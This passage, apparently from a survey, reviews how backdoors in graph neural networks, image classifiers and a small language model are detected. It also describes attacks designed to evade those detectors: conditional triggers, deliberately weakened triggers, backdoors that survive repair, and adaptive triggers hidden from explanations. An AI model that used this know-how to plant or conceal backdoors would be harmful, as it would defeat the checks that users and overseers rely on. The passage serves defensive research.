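The Android experiment showed that added calls alone can activate a backdoor. In a second version, the nodes had 40 features, and the attacker could also increase the counts of 15 kinds of instruction. The success rate was 96.2%, only about two percentage points higher than with edges alone. Xi and colleagues measured trigger costs only in the toxicity experiment, so the difficulties with edge-only triggers are inferred from the definition of cost rather than measured.

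One problem is that the cost scale is coarse. Three nodes have only three pairs between them, and an undirected edge counts as a change of 2. If the search leaves the features alone, the cost for any graph must be 0, 2, 4 or 6. Suppose the inspector records the median cost for each of ten classes, and gets 2 for one class, 4 for eight and 6 for one. The MAD is then zero, so the anomaly index can't be computed because it divides by the MAD. Using the average cost instead of the median gives a finer scale. For example, if 70 graphs need one edge and 30 need two, the average cost is 2.6.

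A few edges may also be enough to flip a benign model's predictions. Zang measured this on Cora, but only for node classification. Graph classifiers would need separate measurements, for each task, of how many edges it takes to flip a benign model compared with a backdoored one.

When the search can change both edges and features, the weight given to an edge affects the ranking, just as the scale of a feature does. For example, a class reached by changing three edges has a total change of 6 if each undirected edge counts twice, and 3 if it counts once. Compared with a class that needs a feature change of 4, it looks harder to reach in the first case and easier in the second.

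The best check is to run an edges-only search alongside the combined one, and to repeat the combined search with several edge weights. A class that needs an unusually small trigger in all of these searches, compared with benign models under the same settings, is a much better suspect than one that stands out at a single weight. In some datasets, node features are also computed from the edges. If degree is a numerical feature, one new edge raises the degree of two nodes, which adds 2 to the measured trigger size on top of the edge itself. The edges-only search should update those features but count only the edges.

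### Classes that are naturally easy to reach

False alarms often occur when a class has strong features of its own. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on a CIFAR-10 classifier and recovered a pattern that sent nearly every image to the class "airplane". Nobody had planted the pattern, but it looked like an airplane, so the classification was fairly reasonable.

The same effect can hide a real backdoor, because the target class doesn't stand out when several ordinary classes are about as easy to reach.

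Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, call such weaknesses "natural trojans". Their report is about TrojAI, a backdoor detection research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA. One of their examples is a model that associates cows with grass because its training pictures usually show both. They describe false alarms as a persistent problem in the programme. As future work, they propose testing whether models with more natural weaknesses set off more false alarms.

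A toxicity model could have a similar weakness. A nitro group, made of one nitrogen and two oxygens, is a warning sign for toxicity in many compounds. Inserting one into a harmless molecule might well flip the prediction to "toxic", and its three atoms would fit within the default trigger size.

An inspector should therefore check how often the recovered pattern occurs in clean graphs of the suspected class, and ask a chemist or malware analyst whether it makes sense in that class. A familiar pattern is more likely to have a natural explanation, but the model could still be backdoored. The attack by Liu and Li starts from real subgraphs around target-class nodes, so its triggers could also pass these checks.

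### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

Lukas and Kerschbaum propose a way to separate planted triggers from natural weaknesses without an independent benign model. The inspector fine-tunes a copy of the suspected model on a small set of trusted images to remove any backdoor. The two models should still share most of their natural weaknesses, so a trigger that works only on the original is more suspicious.

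For each candidate class $c$, their calibrated inversion looks for a trigger $T$ that minimises

$$\ell\big(F_{\text{original}}(x \oplus T), c\big) + \ell\big(F_{\text{repaired}}(x \oplus T), y\big),$$

where $x \oplus T$ is the image with the trigger added and $y$ is its correct class. The first term rewards sending the image to class $c$ in the original model. The second rewards leaving the repaired model's answer correct. A planted trigger can do both, whereas an airplane-like pattern should fool both models.

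The pseudocode for the final score appears to contain a mistake. It subtracts the share of images that the repaired copy classifies correctly from the share that the original model puts into $c$, so a perfect planted trigger would score $1 - 1 = 0$. Subtracting the share that the repaired copy also puts into $c$ would instead give that trigger a score of 1, and a pattern that fools both models a score near 0.

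The table shows the results on two image datasets. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: AUC | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100% | 0.76 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Blended pattern, some poisoned images correctly labelled | 94% | 0.65 | 56% | 0.95 |
| Patch, some poisoned images correctly labelled | 100% | 0.73 | 75% | 1.00 |
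| Adversarial pattern | 98% | 0.68 | 46% | 0.55 |
| Reflection | 38% | 0.70 | 74% | 1.00 |
| Warped image | 29% | 0.65 | 20% | 0.63 |

In separate tests with patches, calibrated inversion beat Neural Cleanse at every number of poisoned images. It was still far from reliable on CIFAR-10, where its AUC was only 0.76 even for the fixed patch. The ImageNet results look much better, but Lukas and Kerschbaum had the resources to train only three models per setting.

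The method can also miss a backdoor that survives the repair, because the planted trigger then works on both the original model and the repaired copy and looks like a natural weakness. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack that confines the backdoor to a small random subset of the model's weights. It still succeeded at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detection AUC was at most 0.66. The attack requires control over training, which the supplier of a pre-trained GNN has.

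An inspector could adapt calibrated inversion to graphs by replacing the image patch with a subgraph. Before relying on this method, the inspector should plant a known trigger in another copy of the network and confirm that the repair removes it.

### Removing a class's ordinary features from the search

Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, deal with naturally easy classes by changing the detector's search. An input can score highly for the target class because it carries the trigger or because it resembles that class, but it can score highly for any other class only by resembling it. Preventing the search from using resemblance should therefore make the target class stand out.

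A linear classifier illustrates the idea. It scores an input $x$ for class $k$ by $w_k^\top x$. For each class, a simple detector finds the highest score that any input of length 1 can reach, then looks for a class with an unusually high maximum.

Suppose class A has weights (5, 0, 0) and class B, the backdoored one, has (0, 3, 2). Clean examples of A use only the first feature, clean examples of B use only the second, and the third belongs to the trigger. For inputs of unit length, the maximum scores are 5 for A and $\sqrt{13} \approx 3.6$ for B, so A wrongly looks like the backdoored class. If the input must also be orthogonal to the clean examples of the class being tested, that class's own feature has to be zero, and the maximum falls to 0 for A but only to 2 for B.

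A deep network needs a softer version. The method first uses clean examples to learn a mask $v_t$ that picks out the internal features the classifier relies on for class $t$. Writing $S(x)$ for the network's internal vector, it then adds a penalty to the search:

$$C_t(z) = \frac{1}{|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_t} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(S(z),\, v_t \odot S(x)\big)\Big).$$

Here $z$ is an input with the candidate trigger, $D_t$ is a set of clean examples of class $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. In the Neural Cleanse version, the inspector still compares patch sizes, but an airplane-like patch for the class "airplane" now incurs a penalty.

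*CSO-LLM*, by an overlapping group (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), shows the problem in a language model with two classes. The group trained a small model to label film reviews as positive or negative and planted the trigger "Tell me seriously." for the positive class, which worked every time. They then ranked about 30,000 tokens by how strongly each pushed the model towards a class. Tokens such as "Effective" and "adept" led the positive list, while "seriously" came 830th.

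The most effective single token pointed to the negative class, so a detector based on it would have identified the wrong target class. The gap between the two classes was also larger in the clean model (0.22) than in the backdoored one (0.18), so any threshold that flagged the backdoored model would have flagged the clean one too. GTA caused the same problem in the toxicity experiment.

With the orthogonality penalty, "seriously" rose to second place. The penalty had a weight of 50, so it contributed about 5 to the token's score, while the token's effect on the prediction contributed 0.8. The new ranking therefore depended mostly on how little a token resembled genuine positive language, and the choice of weight strongly affects it.

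GTA could make this method less effective on graphs. It pulls the vectors of triggered graphs towards those of the target class, so a penalty on the graph's final vector could suppress the planted trigger along with the ordinary features. Applying the penalty at an earlier layer might avoid this. Encouragingly, Li and colleagues report that the image version still worked against triggers containing features of the target class, but neither paper tests a GNN.

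### Large triggers

A test that looks for unusually small changes can miss a trigger that makes a large one. Lukas and Kerschbaum give the example of a faint reflection across a photograph. A person may barely notice it, but it alters so many pixels that its L1 distance is large. Even if a search recovered the reflection exactly, the test might classify it as normal.

A feature-based trigger can make a large total change to a graph while barely changing each node. For example, adding 0.1 to one feature on every node of an average Windows malware graph produces a total change of 60.6. The inspector can record the largest change to any one node and the number of nodes changed, as well as the total, because a trigger that looks ordinary by one measure may be unusual by another.

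A trigger with many nodes may also exceed the limit set for the search. BadImplant adds about 24 nodes to a CIFAR-10 graph, so a three-node search could fail for every class. The inspector can raise the limit in steps and plot the success rate for each class. A sudden jump for one class would be worth investigating. For large triggers, the inspector needs to compare the results carefully with those from benign models, because replacing half a molecule could change the prediction even without a backdoor.

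A backdoor planted with a large trigger can still be detected. In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, the search sometimes found a much smaller patch that activated the same backdoor. Calibrated inversion also detected reflections perfectly in the small ImageNet test, although it searches for one constant pattern. Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest that backdoored models become more sensitive in general to changes towards the target class.

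### Triggers that work only on some inputs

In *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023) train a model to respond to a trigger only when the input also has some harmless feature. A face-recognition model might misidentify people who wear sunglasses while smiling, but recognise them correctly if they do only one. The attack evaded eleven defences, including Neural Cleanse. The trigger in these tests was a white square in a fixed position. Neural Cleanse should find such a trigger easily in an ordinary backdoor, so the extra condition must have caused the failure.

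Suppose a toxicity model has a trigger that works only on molecules with a ring, and 40% of the molecules in the inspector's sample have a ring. Apart from ordinary errors, the trigger can flip the model's predictions for at most 40% of the sample. If the inspector searches for a change that must flip at least 95%, the search has to find some other change, and the inspector may learn nothing about the backdoor from the size of that change.

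A backdoor that works on only some graphs might still be visible in how the share of flipped graphs changes with trigger size. If the search records how many graphs each candidate trigger flips, the curve for one class could rise to 40% with small triggers, level off, and rise again only with much larger ones. The inspector can then check whether the graphs in the first group have something in common and repeat the search on that group alone. Without such a pattern, the inspector has to group graphs by known properties, such as size or the presence of a ring. Testing five groups for each of two classes takes ten searches. If each search has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40%.

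Other attacks limit the trigger to certain source classes. In standard attacks of this kind, the trigger often also works on classes the attacker didn't intend. Yang and colleagues reduce this by adding the trigger to training examples from other classes while keeping their correct labels. They found the resulting backdoor substantially harder to detect. The natural response is to search from each source class separately. In a binary task there is only one possible source class, so the attacker gains nothing from this restriction, but they can still limit the trigger to graphs that meet some other condition, such as containing a ring.

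### Backdoors with deliberately low success rates

An attacker can deliberately make a trigger unreliable. In *Low-ASR Backdoors*, Riaz and Yu (2026) start with a conventional backdoored image classifier and train it further on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger. This gradually weakens the trigger, and the attacker stops when its success rate reaches a chosen low range. The detection signals of Neural Cleanse and three other defences weakened along with the trigger, until the defences classified the models as benign.

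The attacker keeps a copy of the model and uses it to find one of the rare inputs that still work. If each triggered input has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, testing 60 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can do this in private and submit only the successful input.

An attacker with a copy of the model could also make an ordinary adversarial example, so they don't strictly need the backdoor, but it makes the attack easier. Riaz and Yu found that triggered images needed substantially fewer optimisation steps to reach the target class in the weakened models than in clean ones.

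TrojAI's results are less consistent. Reese and colleagues tested detectors on backdoored question-answering language models with weak triggers. Most of the triggers scored between 0.1 and 0.4, while the original contest had required at least 0.75. The median detector's AUC fell by less than 0.05. A later contest used larger language models, and its organisers had originally left out 12 because their triggers didn't work well enough. Four detectors that had been perfect on the original models varied widely on these 12, and the worst did little better than guessing. Riaz and Yu trained their models to suppress the trigger's effect, which may explain why detection suffered more consistently in their study.

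On a graph, a weakened trigger might raise the probability of the target class from 0.10 to 0.35 without changing the predicted label, which counts as a failure under the MPC. An inspector could record the average change in probability for a fixed trigger size, or count the optimisation steps needed to reach each class, and compare both with benign models. Counting label flips alone would be especially unhelpful on data such as the Bitcoin graphs, where even a clean GNN makes many of the same errors.

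### Searches that stop at a poor solution

A search can also miss a trigger that it can represent. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that Neural Cleanse often produced a generic pattern that barely resembled the planted patch. Many unrelated patterns already achieved a high success rate, so continuing towards the real trigger offered little improvement.

Studies disagree on how model size affects backdoor detection. Qiu and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse got worse at distinguishing backdoored models from clean ones as networks became deeper. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that it often missed backdoors in their smaller models and did better on larger ones, although the triggers it recovered from the larger models were less accurate. Even if a search works on one GNN, an inspector can't assume it will work on another of similar size.

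Large differences between repeated runs suggest that the search is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove that it has found the smallest trigger. A more informative check is to plant a known trigger in a copy of the model and run the search on it. Suppose the known trigger has size 6 per graph and meets the required success rate. The true minimum can't be more than 6, so if the search returns 11, it has missed the minimum. If this keeps happening, a pass on the original model is very weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

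Lukas and Kerschbaum similarly chose settings for the defences they tested. They planted a simple patch backdoor in their own model and kept the settings that worked best against it. A GNN inspector should try several kinds of trigger, since settings that recover a shared triangle may not recover an edge-only or adaptive trigger.

### What TrojAI found across other kinds of model

The broadest evidence on how well trigger inversion works comes from TrojAI, where teams submitted detectors and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues report that inversion performed acceptably in more than half of rounds. Their results for three teams cover 17 rounds of image, text, reinforcement-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and the best inversion method had an AUC above 0.9 in 15 of them.

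Those successes took a lot of tuning. Detectors were often very sensitive to their settings and could overfit to the models in a particular round. Different versions of the approach gave very different results even on the same models. In one image-classification round in 2021, the three teams' inversion methods had AUCs of 0.93, 0.90 and 0.61.

Reese and colleagues also note that inversion relies on the trigger being small and consistent, the assumption that causes the most trouble with adaptive graph triggers. They add that inversion can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same class or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

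Moving a method to a new kind of model can require a substantial redesign. One TrojAI team built a scanner for object detectors, which locate and label objects in a picture, and tested it on 594 models. It averaged 94% accuracy, compared with 61% for six methods adapted from image classification. For language models, the same team's specialised method had an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five adapted search techniques. The team made the adaptations itself, so the gaps may somewhat overstate the advantage of its own methods. Even so, the results give little reason to expect an image method to work on graphs after a few small changes.

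None of the 17 rounds tested a GNN. In their 2024 survey of graph backdoors, Yang and colleagues suggest, as a direction for future research, that defenders without access to a GNN's parameters or training graphs could borrow trigger recovery from computer vision.

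## Looking for evidence other than trigger size

An inspector with access to the training data can choose from many other methods, though nearly all of them judge single graphs or nodes rather than the model. If only the weights are available, the inspector has to borrow methods from research on images.

### Explaining predictions on training graphs

A poisoned training graph usually has the wrong label, so a model that has learned the backdoor must be predicting that label from the trigger. An explainability tool should therefore find the trigger.

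GNNExplainer, the best-known tool of this kind, gives every node and edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and multiplies the graph by these values. It then adjusts the masks to minimise

$$L(y, \hat{y}^S) + \lambda\left(\lVert M^E\rVert + \lVert M^V\rVert + H(M^E) + H(M^V)\right),$$

where $M^V$ and $M^E$ are the node and edge masks and $\hat{y}^S$ is the model's prediction on the masked graph. The first term keeps that prediction close to the label $y$. The next two penalise keeping much of the graph, and the entropy terms $H$ push each mask value towards 0 or 1. The nodes and edges that keep high values form the explanatory subgraph.

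*Identifying Backdoored Graphs in Graph Neural Network Training* (Downer, Wang and Wang, 2024) found that these subgraphs are poor evidence by themselves. The subgraph kept all six trigger edges in an example from MUTAG, a dataset of chemical compounds, but in an example from the citation dataset DBLP it kept the trigger's nodes and lost most of its edges. Two other explainability tools were just as inconsistent.

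XGBD, an earlier method by Guan and colleagues, uses the model's loss on the explanatory subgraph instead of the subgraph's contents. Work on images had found that a network's loss falls faster on poisoned training examples than on ordinary ones. Explanations should widen this difference on graphs. A trigger is enough to produce the target label without the rest of the graph, so the loss stays low when the model is given only the explanatory subgraph. Reducing an ordinary graph to its explanatory subgraph usually removes some of the evidence for its label, which should raise the loss. XGBD flags a training sample when the loss on its explanatory subgraph is below a threshold.

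The assumption fails when a model also classifies ordinary samples from small subgraphs. In *DShield* (2025), Yu, Ma and colleagues tested XGBD on node classification, where it mostly failed. With GNNExplainer supplying the subgraphs, GTA's success rate on Cora fell only from 96.2% to 83.8%, and UGBA's from 97.5% to 80.8%. XGBD cut the success rate of GCBA, a clean-label attack, from 81.7% to 4.6%, but on PubMed GCBA still succeeded 97.3% of the time.

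### Combining seven weak signals

Downer and colleagues still use GNNExplainer but collect more information from it. Their method is used to evaluate training graphs. The defender needs those graphs, a model trained on them and a separate set of clean graphs. The method computes seven metrics for each graph.

| Metric | What it measures | Expected in a poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The highest class probability on the explanatory subgraph | Higher |
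| Explainability score | How much more the prediction depends on the subgraph than on the rest | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely edges connect the subgraph's nodes in the original graph | Higher |
| Node degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies across the whole graph | Higher |
| Subgraph degree variance | The same variation within the subgraph | Higher |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss drops most sharply | Earlier |
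| Curvature | How much of the loss's total fall has happened by that step | Higher |

The explainability score compares three predictions: one on the whole graph, one on the subgraph and one on what remains after removing it. Let $d$, $d_S$ and $d_C$ be the distances from these predictions to the graph's label. The score is

$$|d - d_C| - |d - d_S|.$$

Suppose a model gives the target class a probability of 0.95 on a poisoned graph, 0.93 on the subgraph and 0.20 on the remainder. With two classes and Euclidean distance, the score is $\sqrt{2}\,(0.75 - 0.02) \approx 1.03$. For a clean graph where the same three probabilities are 0.90, 0.75 and 0.70, the score is about 0.07, because neither part alone determines the prediction.

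The last two metrics can reverse direction when triggers are small, so Downer and colleagues measure how many standard deviations each of these values lies from the clean average. By default, they set the threshold for each metric at the 25th or 75th percentile of the clean graphs, and they recommend flagging a training graph when at least two metrics cross their thresholds.

They tested 1,786 attack configurations on six graph-classification datasets. Besides random and clean-label triggers, the attacks included random triggers on the least important nodes (LIN), small patterns that resemble natural ones (Motif-Backdoor) and edge changes fitted to each graph (TRAP). They report the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged graphs that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned graphs that the method flags).

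The last column of the table is an estimate of the F1 score that a defender would get by flagging every graph.

| Attack | Seven metrics, two required | XGBD | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Clean-label | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| TRAP | 0.79 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| LIN | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Adaptive | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

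The estimates come from the accuracy figures that Downer and colleagues publish. When the method requires all seven metrics, it flags almost no graphs, so its accuracy is close to the share of clean graphs in the test. This accuracy is 53% for random triggers and 13% for clean-label triggers, so about 47% of the graphs in the random-trigger tests and 87% in the clean-label tests probably carried a trigger. By comparison, the attacks poisoned 20% of the training graphs.

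The results at different thresholds fit this explanation. The highest F1 score against clean-label triggers, 0.933, came from flagging every graph with at least one metric past the median for clean graphs. If the seven metrics were independent, that rule would flag about 99% of clean graphs.

Against random triggers, the method does better than flagging every graph, but it would still raise many false alarms when poisoning is rare. With three metrics required, its average accuracy and F1 score imply that it found just over 80% of the poisoned graphs and flagged about 20% of the clean ones. If 5% of 1,000 training graphs were poisoned, it would flag around 42 of the 50 poisoned graphs and 190 of the 950 clean ones, so only about 18% of its alarms would be correct.

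Downer and colleagues report top F1 scores of 0.846 to 0.911, depending on the attack. These scores come from the most favourable dataset and the most favourable number of required metrics, and a defender can't choose that number without knowing which graphs are poisoned. The amount of clean data mattered less. With only 20 clean graphs to set the thresholds, the average F1 against random triggers was 0.76 when two metrics were required.

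### An attack on the explanation

Downer and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack against their own method. A small network scores every edge missing from a graph, and the attacker adds the highest-scoring one. The attacker then simulates GNNExplainer on the altered graph and adjusts the scoring network to lower the new edge's mask value, so that the explanation leaves it out. After each round, the attacker poisons the training set with the latest triggers and retrains a substitute classifier on it.

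The attack lowered the average F1 from 0.79 for random triggers to 0.72 when detection required two metrics. It hides edges from the explanation but doesn't directly control how quickly the explainer's loss falls. Elbow and curvature contributed most often to its detection in borderline cases, so an attack that also targeted those metrics might be harder to detect.

Downer and colleagues could not test GTA because of problems with the source code. They argue that their adaptive attack shows robustness against optimised triggers, but that attack only adds edges, whereas GTA also generates new features.

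The same metrics could screen incoming graphs, using the predicted label in place of the training label. False alarms would then matter even more, because most deployed models rarely receive a trigger.

### Dropping edges, and triggers that have none

In node classification, the defender often has one large graph with an unknown number of poisoned nodes. Several recent defences identify suspicious nodes in that graph and then train a new network. Researchers commonly test them on Cora, PubMed, OGB-arxiv (a citation graph of 169,343 papers) and Flickr (a graph of 89,250 images).

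RIGBD, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), deletes random edges and measures how much each node's prediction varies. If a poisoned node has four genuine neighbours and one edge to a trigger, the model might give the target class a probability of 0.95 with the trigger edge and 0.10 after it is deleted. An ordinary node's prediction should be more stable because its neighbours mostly support the same answer. RIGBD treats unstable nodes as poisoned and reduces their influence when it trains a new network.

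A feature-based trigger has no trigger edge to delete. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* tests RIGBD on SPEAR, an attack that changes only node features, and finds that deleting edges affects poisoned and clean nodes about equally. SPEAR's success rate under RIGBD was 62.3% on Cora, 90.0% on PubMed, 100.0% on Flickr and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv. In the same study, the three subgraph attacks succeeded less than 15% of the time.

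CoGBD, the defence proposed in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, instead checks whether a node's features fit its surroundings. It starts from a measure called feature-based homophily,

$$H(v) = \text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u \in N(v)\}\big),$$

the similarity between node $v$'s features and the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes poisoned by SPEAR. The difference was much smaller on Flickr, at 0.32 against 0.31, so the average similarity can't always separate the two groups.

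CoGBD trains a network to reconstruct each node's features and the combined features of its neighbourhood. The training also rewards agreement between the node's own features and the reconstructed neighbourhood. Most nodes in the graph are clean, so the network mostly learns their patterns and should make larger errors on poisoned nodes and triggers.

By default, CoGBD treats the 3% of nodes with the largest reconstruction errors as suspicious. It removes the edges of suspected trigger nodes and trains the new classifier to be less confident in the labels of suspected victims. The strength of this correction depends on the reconstruction error, which limits the damage when a suspicious node is clean.

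| Dataset | SPEAR's success: undefended | SPEAR's success: CoGBD | Clean accuracy: undefended | Clean accuracy: CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.27% | 0.00% | 84.07% | 83.41% |
| PubMed | 92.84% | 7.27% | 84.91% | 84.76% |
| Flickr | 100.00% | 0.00% | 44.33% | 43.62% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.56% | 0.00% | 66.90% | 67.23% |

CoGBD also kept the success rates of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA below 3% on all four datasets. It found fewer of DPGBA's trigger nodes, 69% on OGB-arxiv, because that attack makes its triggers resemble ordinary data, but finding 86% of the victims was enough to cut the success rate to 0.06%. Without the reconstruction term that compares a node with its neighbourhood, DPGBA succeeded 79.3% of the time.

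CoGBD's main tests don't include an attacker who deliberately keeps triggered nodes consistent with their neighbourhood. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* gives a proof that effective attacks lower feature-based homophily on average, but an average gap doesn't guarantee that a defender can identify individual nodes.

### Nodes that are easy to guess or unusually influential

PRAETORIAN, the defence by Yang and colleagues in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, also tries to reconstruct each node's hidden features, but treats a small error as suspicious.

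A node can be unlike its neighbours and still be predictable from them, so this need not contradict CoGBD. Suppose every trigger connects a node with features (1, 0) to another with features (0, 1). The two vectors have no overlap, yet a network that has learned the pattern can predict either one exactly from the other. The two defences therefore respond to different properties of a trigger, and their scores aren't interchangeable.

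PRAETORIAN combines this internal-correlation score with a score for node $i$'s influence on its neighbours:

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)}\Big(\text{KL}(y_j \parallel \bar{y}_j) + \text{JS}(y_j \parallel \bar{y}_j)\Big).$$

Here $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are the predictions for neighbour $j$ before and after masking node $i$'s features, and KL and JS both measure the difference between probability distributions.

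Yang and colleagues argue that an attack has to show up in at least one of these measures. To outweigh the genuine evidence about a victim, the trigger needs either a few very influential nodes or many nodes that work together. Using many nodes tends to create the predictable patterns that the reconstruction detects.

The experiments support using both measures. GTA still succeeded 96.0% of the time on OGB-arxiv when the method used only reconstruction, and UGBA succeeded 99.1% of the time when it used only influence. The complete method reduced both success rates to almost zero.

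To find suspicious nodes, PRAETORIAN ranks the labelled nodes by their combined scores and looks for the largest gap. If the scores don't separate into two groups, it flags nothing. This makes it more useful for judging whether the data contains poison than a method that always removes a fixed percentage of nodes.

Across the four datasets and four attacks (random subgraphs, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA), the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 85.01% to 0.55%. Average clean accuracy was 68.83% with the defence, compared with 67.89% for the undefended backdoored models and 69.45% for models trained on clean graphs.

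Most of this protection depended on how the new network was trained. When Yang and colleagues removed the detected nodes and retrained normally, the attacks still succeeded 66.07% of the time on average. PRAETORIAN also trains the new network not to associate the detected triggers and victims with the target class.

The hardest attack for PRAETORIAN combined a one-node trigger with correct labels. A single node has no internal pattern for the reconstruction to detect. If the victim already belongs to the target class, hiding the trigger also has little effect on the model's prediction for it. In one version of this attack, with ten poisoned nodes on Cora, PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the trigger nodes, and the attack still succeeded 18.1% of the time, down from 53.7%.

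In another test, the attacker added noise to random triggers and poisoned more nodes. Reaching a success rate of 80% required large triggers or at least 80 poisoned nodes, and lowered clean accuracy by at least 10 percentage points. These experiments all add trigger nodes to the graph. The influence score measures changes in the neighbours' predictions, so it might not detect a trigger in the victim's own features.

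### Comparing training with and without labels

DShield, the defence by Yu and colleagues, deals more directly with correctly labelled poison. It checks the labelled nodes of an untrusted graph and needs no clean data.

DShield trains two networks on the graph, one with labels in the usual way and the other with only features and edges. In the first network, training draws the vector of a wrongly labelled victim close to those of genuine target-class nodes. The label plays no part in training the second network, so there the victim's vector should remain far from theirs.

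For each pair of nodes with the same label, DShield measures how much farther apart they are in the second network:

$$D_s = \max(D_{\text{without labels}} - D_{\text{with labels}},\ 0).$$

If a victim and an ordinary target-class node are 9 units apart without labels and 2 units apart with them, the difference is 7. For two ordinary nodes that are 3 units apart without labels and 2 with them, the difference is only 1.

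This comparison doesn't help with clean-label attacks, because the victim's true class is already the target class. DShield therefore also identifies which features contribute to each prediction. Known clean-label attacks make the model rely too heavily on the features they alter, so the poisoned nodes have unusual sets of important features that resemble one another.

DShield combines the two comparisons and groups the nodes within each label. It assumes that most nodes with a given label are clean, takes the largest group as normal, and treats the rest as candidates. It then gives each label a suspicion score and looks for outliers using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with trigger sizes. The published formula selects scores below the threshold. This appears to be a misprint, since the method needs to select unusually high scores.

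This rule fails with two classes for the same reason the anomaly index does, but all four node-classification datasets have at least three.

Yu and colleagues tested ten attacks with incorrect labels and two with correct ones. The table gives some of the results for a standard GNN, including the cases where DShield did worst.

| Attack and dataset | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: DShield | Clean accuracy: undefended | Clean accuracy: DShield |
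|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, Cora | 96.22% | 0.74% | 82.74% | 81.92% |
| GCBA (clean-label), Cora | 81.74% | 1.11% | 84.74% | 81.18% |
| PerCBA (clean-label), PubMed | 100.00% | 8.09% | 85.23% | 83.69% |
| Random subgraph, PubMed | 62.84% | 35.91% | 85.17% | 82.01% |
| TRAP, PubMed | 48.34% | 45.77% | 85.21% | 82.17% |
| GB-FGSM (one-node trigger), OGB-arxiv | 82.91% | 35.72% | 60.14% | 60.10% |

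Some of the remaining success on PubMed may not come from a backdoor at all. Yu and colleagues also designed five adaptive attacks, some of which combine two existing attacks with different target classes, and applied their triggers to models trained on unpoisoned graphs. On PubMed, triggers from four of the five still succeeded 38% to 40% of the time. The strongest of these attacks on PubMed succeeded 32.6% of the time after DShield, compared with 40.2% in an unpoisoned model.

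A recovered trigger that succeeds 40% of the time on a suspected model isn't strong evidence of a backdoor.

DShield also reduced clean accuracy more under the adaptive attacks. Against an attack designed to avoid detection by the label-free network, it cut the attack success rate on Cora from 84.5% to 4.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 84.1% to 76.9%.

### Looking for outliers

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler defence, Multidimensional Anomaly Detection (MAD), in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks*. This MAD is unrelated to the median absolute deviation.

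One of MAD's three measurements is the standard deviation of each node's feature values, because the networks that generate triggers often produce unnatural features. Another is the distance between the vectors of connected nodes, which may be large where a trigger joins its victim.

The third measurement is the entropy of each node's predicted class probabilities, which is low when the model is confident. Probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 give an entropy of about 0.15, while three equal probabilities give 1.10. Triggers tend to make the model unusually confident in the target class.

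MAD removes the most extreme 3% of nodes or edges on each measurement for Cora and PubMed, and 1% for Flickr and OGB-arxiv. Zhao and colleagues tested it against GTA, UGBA, DPGBA and a clean-label version of UGBA, using three GNN architectures. With MAD, the average attack success rate never exceeded 3.76%, and clean accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of that of the undefended models.

Removing a fixed percentage of nodes cleans the data but doesn't show whether it was poisoned. On Cora, the attacks poison 10 nodes and typically add 3 trigger nodes to each, for a total of 30. The most extreme 3% of a 2,166-node training graph is 65 nodes, so many of the removed nodes must be clean. MAD would also remove nodes from an entirely clean graph.

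Zhao and colleagues also found that loosening the cutoffs could sharply increase the attack's success rate, and they recommend tuning the cutoffs for each dataset. They didn't test an attacker who keeps feature variation and prediction confidence within the normal range, or a trigger made only of features.

### Comparing the results

UGBA is the most convenient attack for comparing these defences because all the studies include it. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, both as percentages, from the study that proposed the defence.

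| Dataset | CoGBD | PRAETORIAN | DShield | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.00 / 84.30 | 0.89 / 81.93 | 1.33 / 82.15 | 2.07 / 83.43 |
| PubMed | 1.12 / 84.33 | 3.67 / 84.47 | 2.24 / 84.70 | 0.82 / 85.10 |
| Flickr | 0.00 / 44.36 | 0.00 / 42.92 | 3.49 / 50.64 | 0.00 / 45.16 |
| OGB-arxiv | 2.88 / 65.42 | 0.05 / 65.91 | 0.00 / 58.32 | 0.00 / 65.33 |

These small differences don't establish which defence is best, because the studies use different data splits and numbers of poisoned nodes, and the groups tuned their own methods.

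The results for RIGBD show how much such choices can matter. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* and Zhao and colleagues both report success rates below 15% for the subgraph attacks they tested against it, while Yang and colleagues report an average of 55.4%. On OGB-arxiv, Yang and colleagues found that GTA succeeded 94.6% of the time under RIGBD, while *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports 0%. These two studies each poisoned 565 nodes and used three-node triggers, so the size of the attack can't explain the disagreement.

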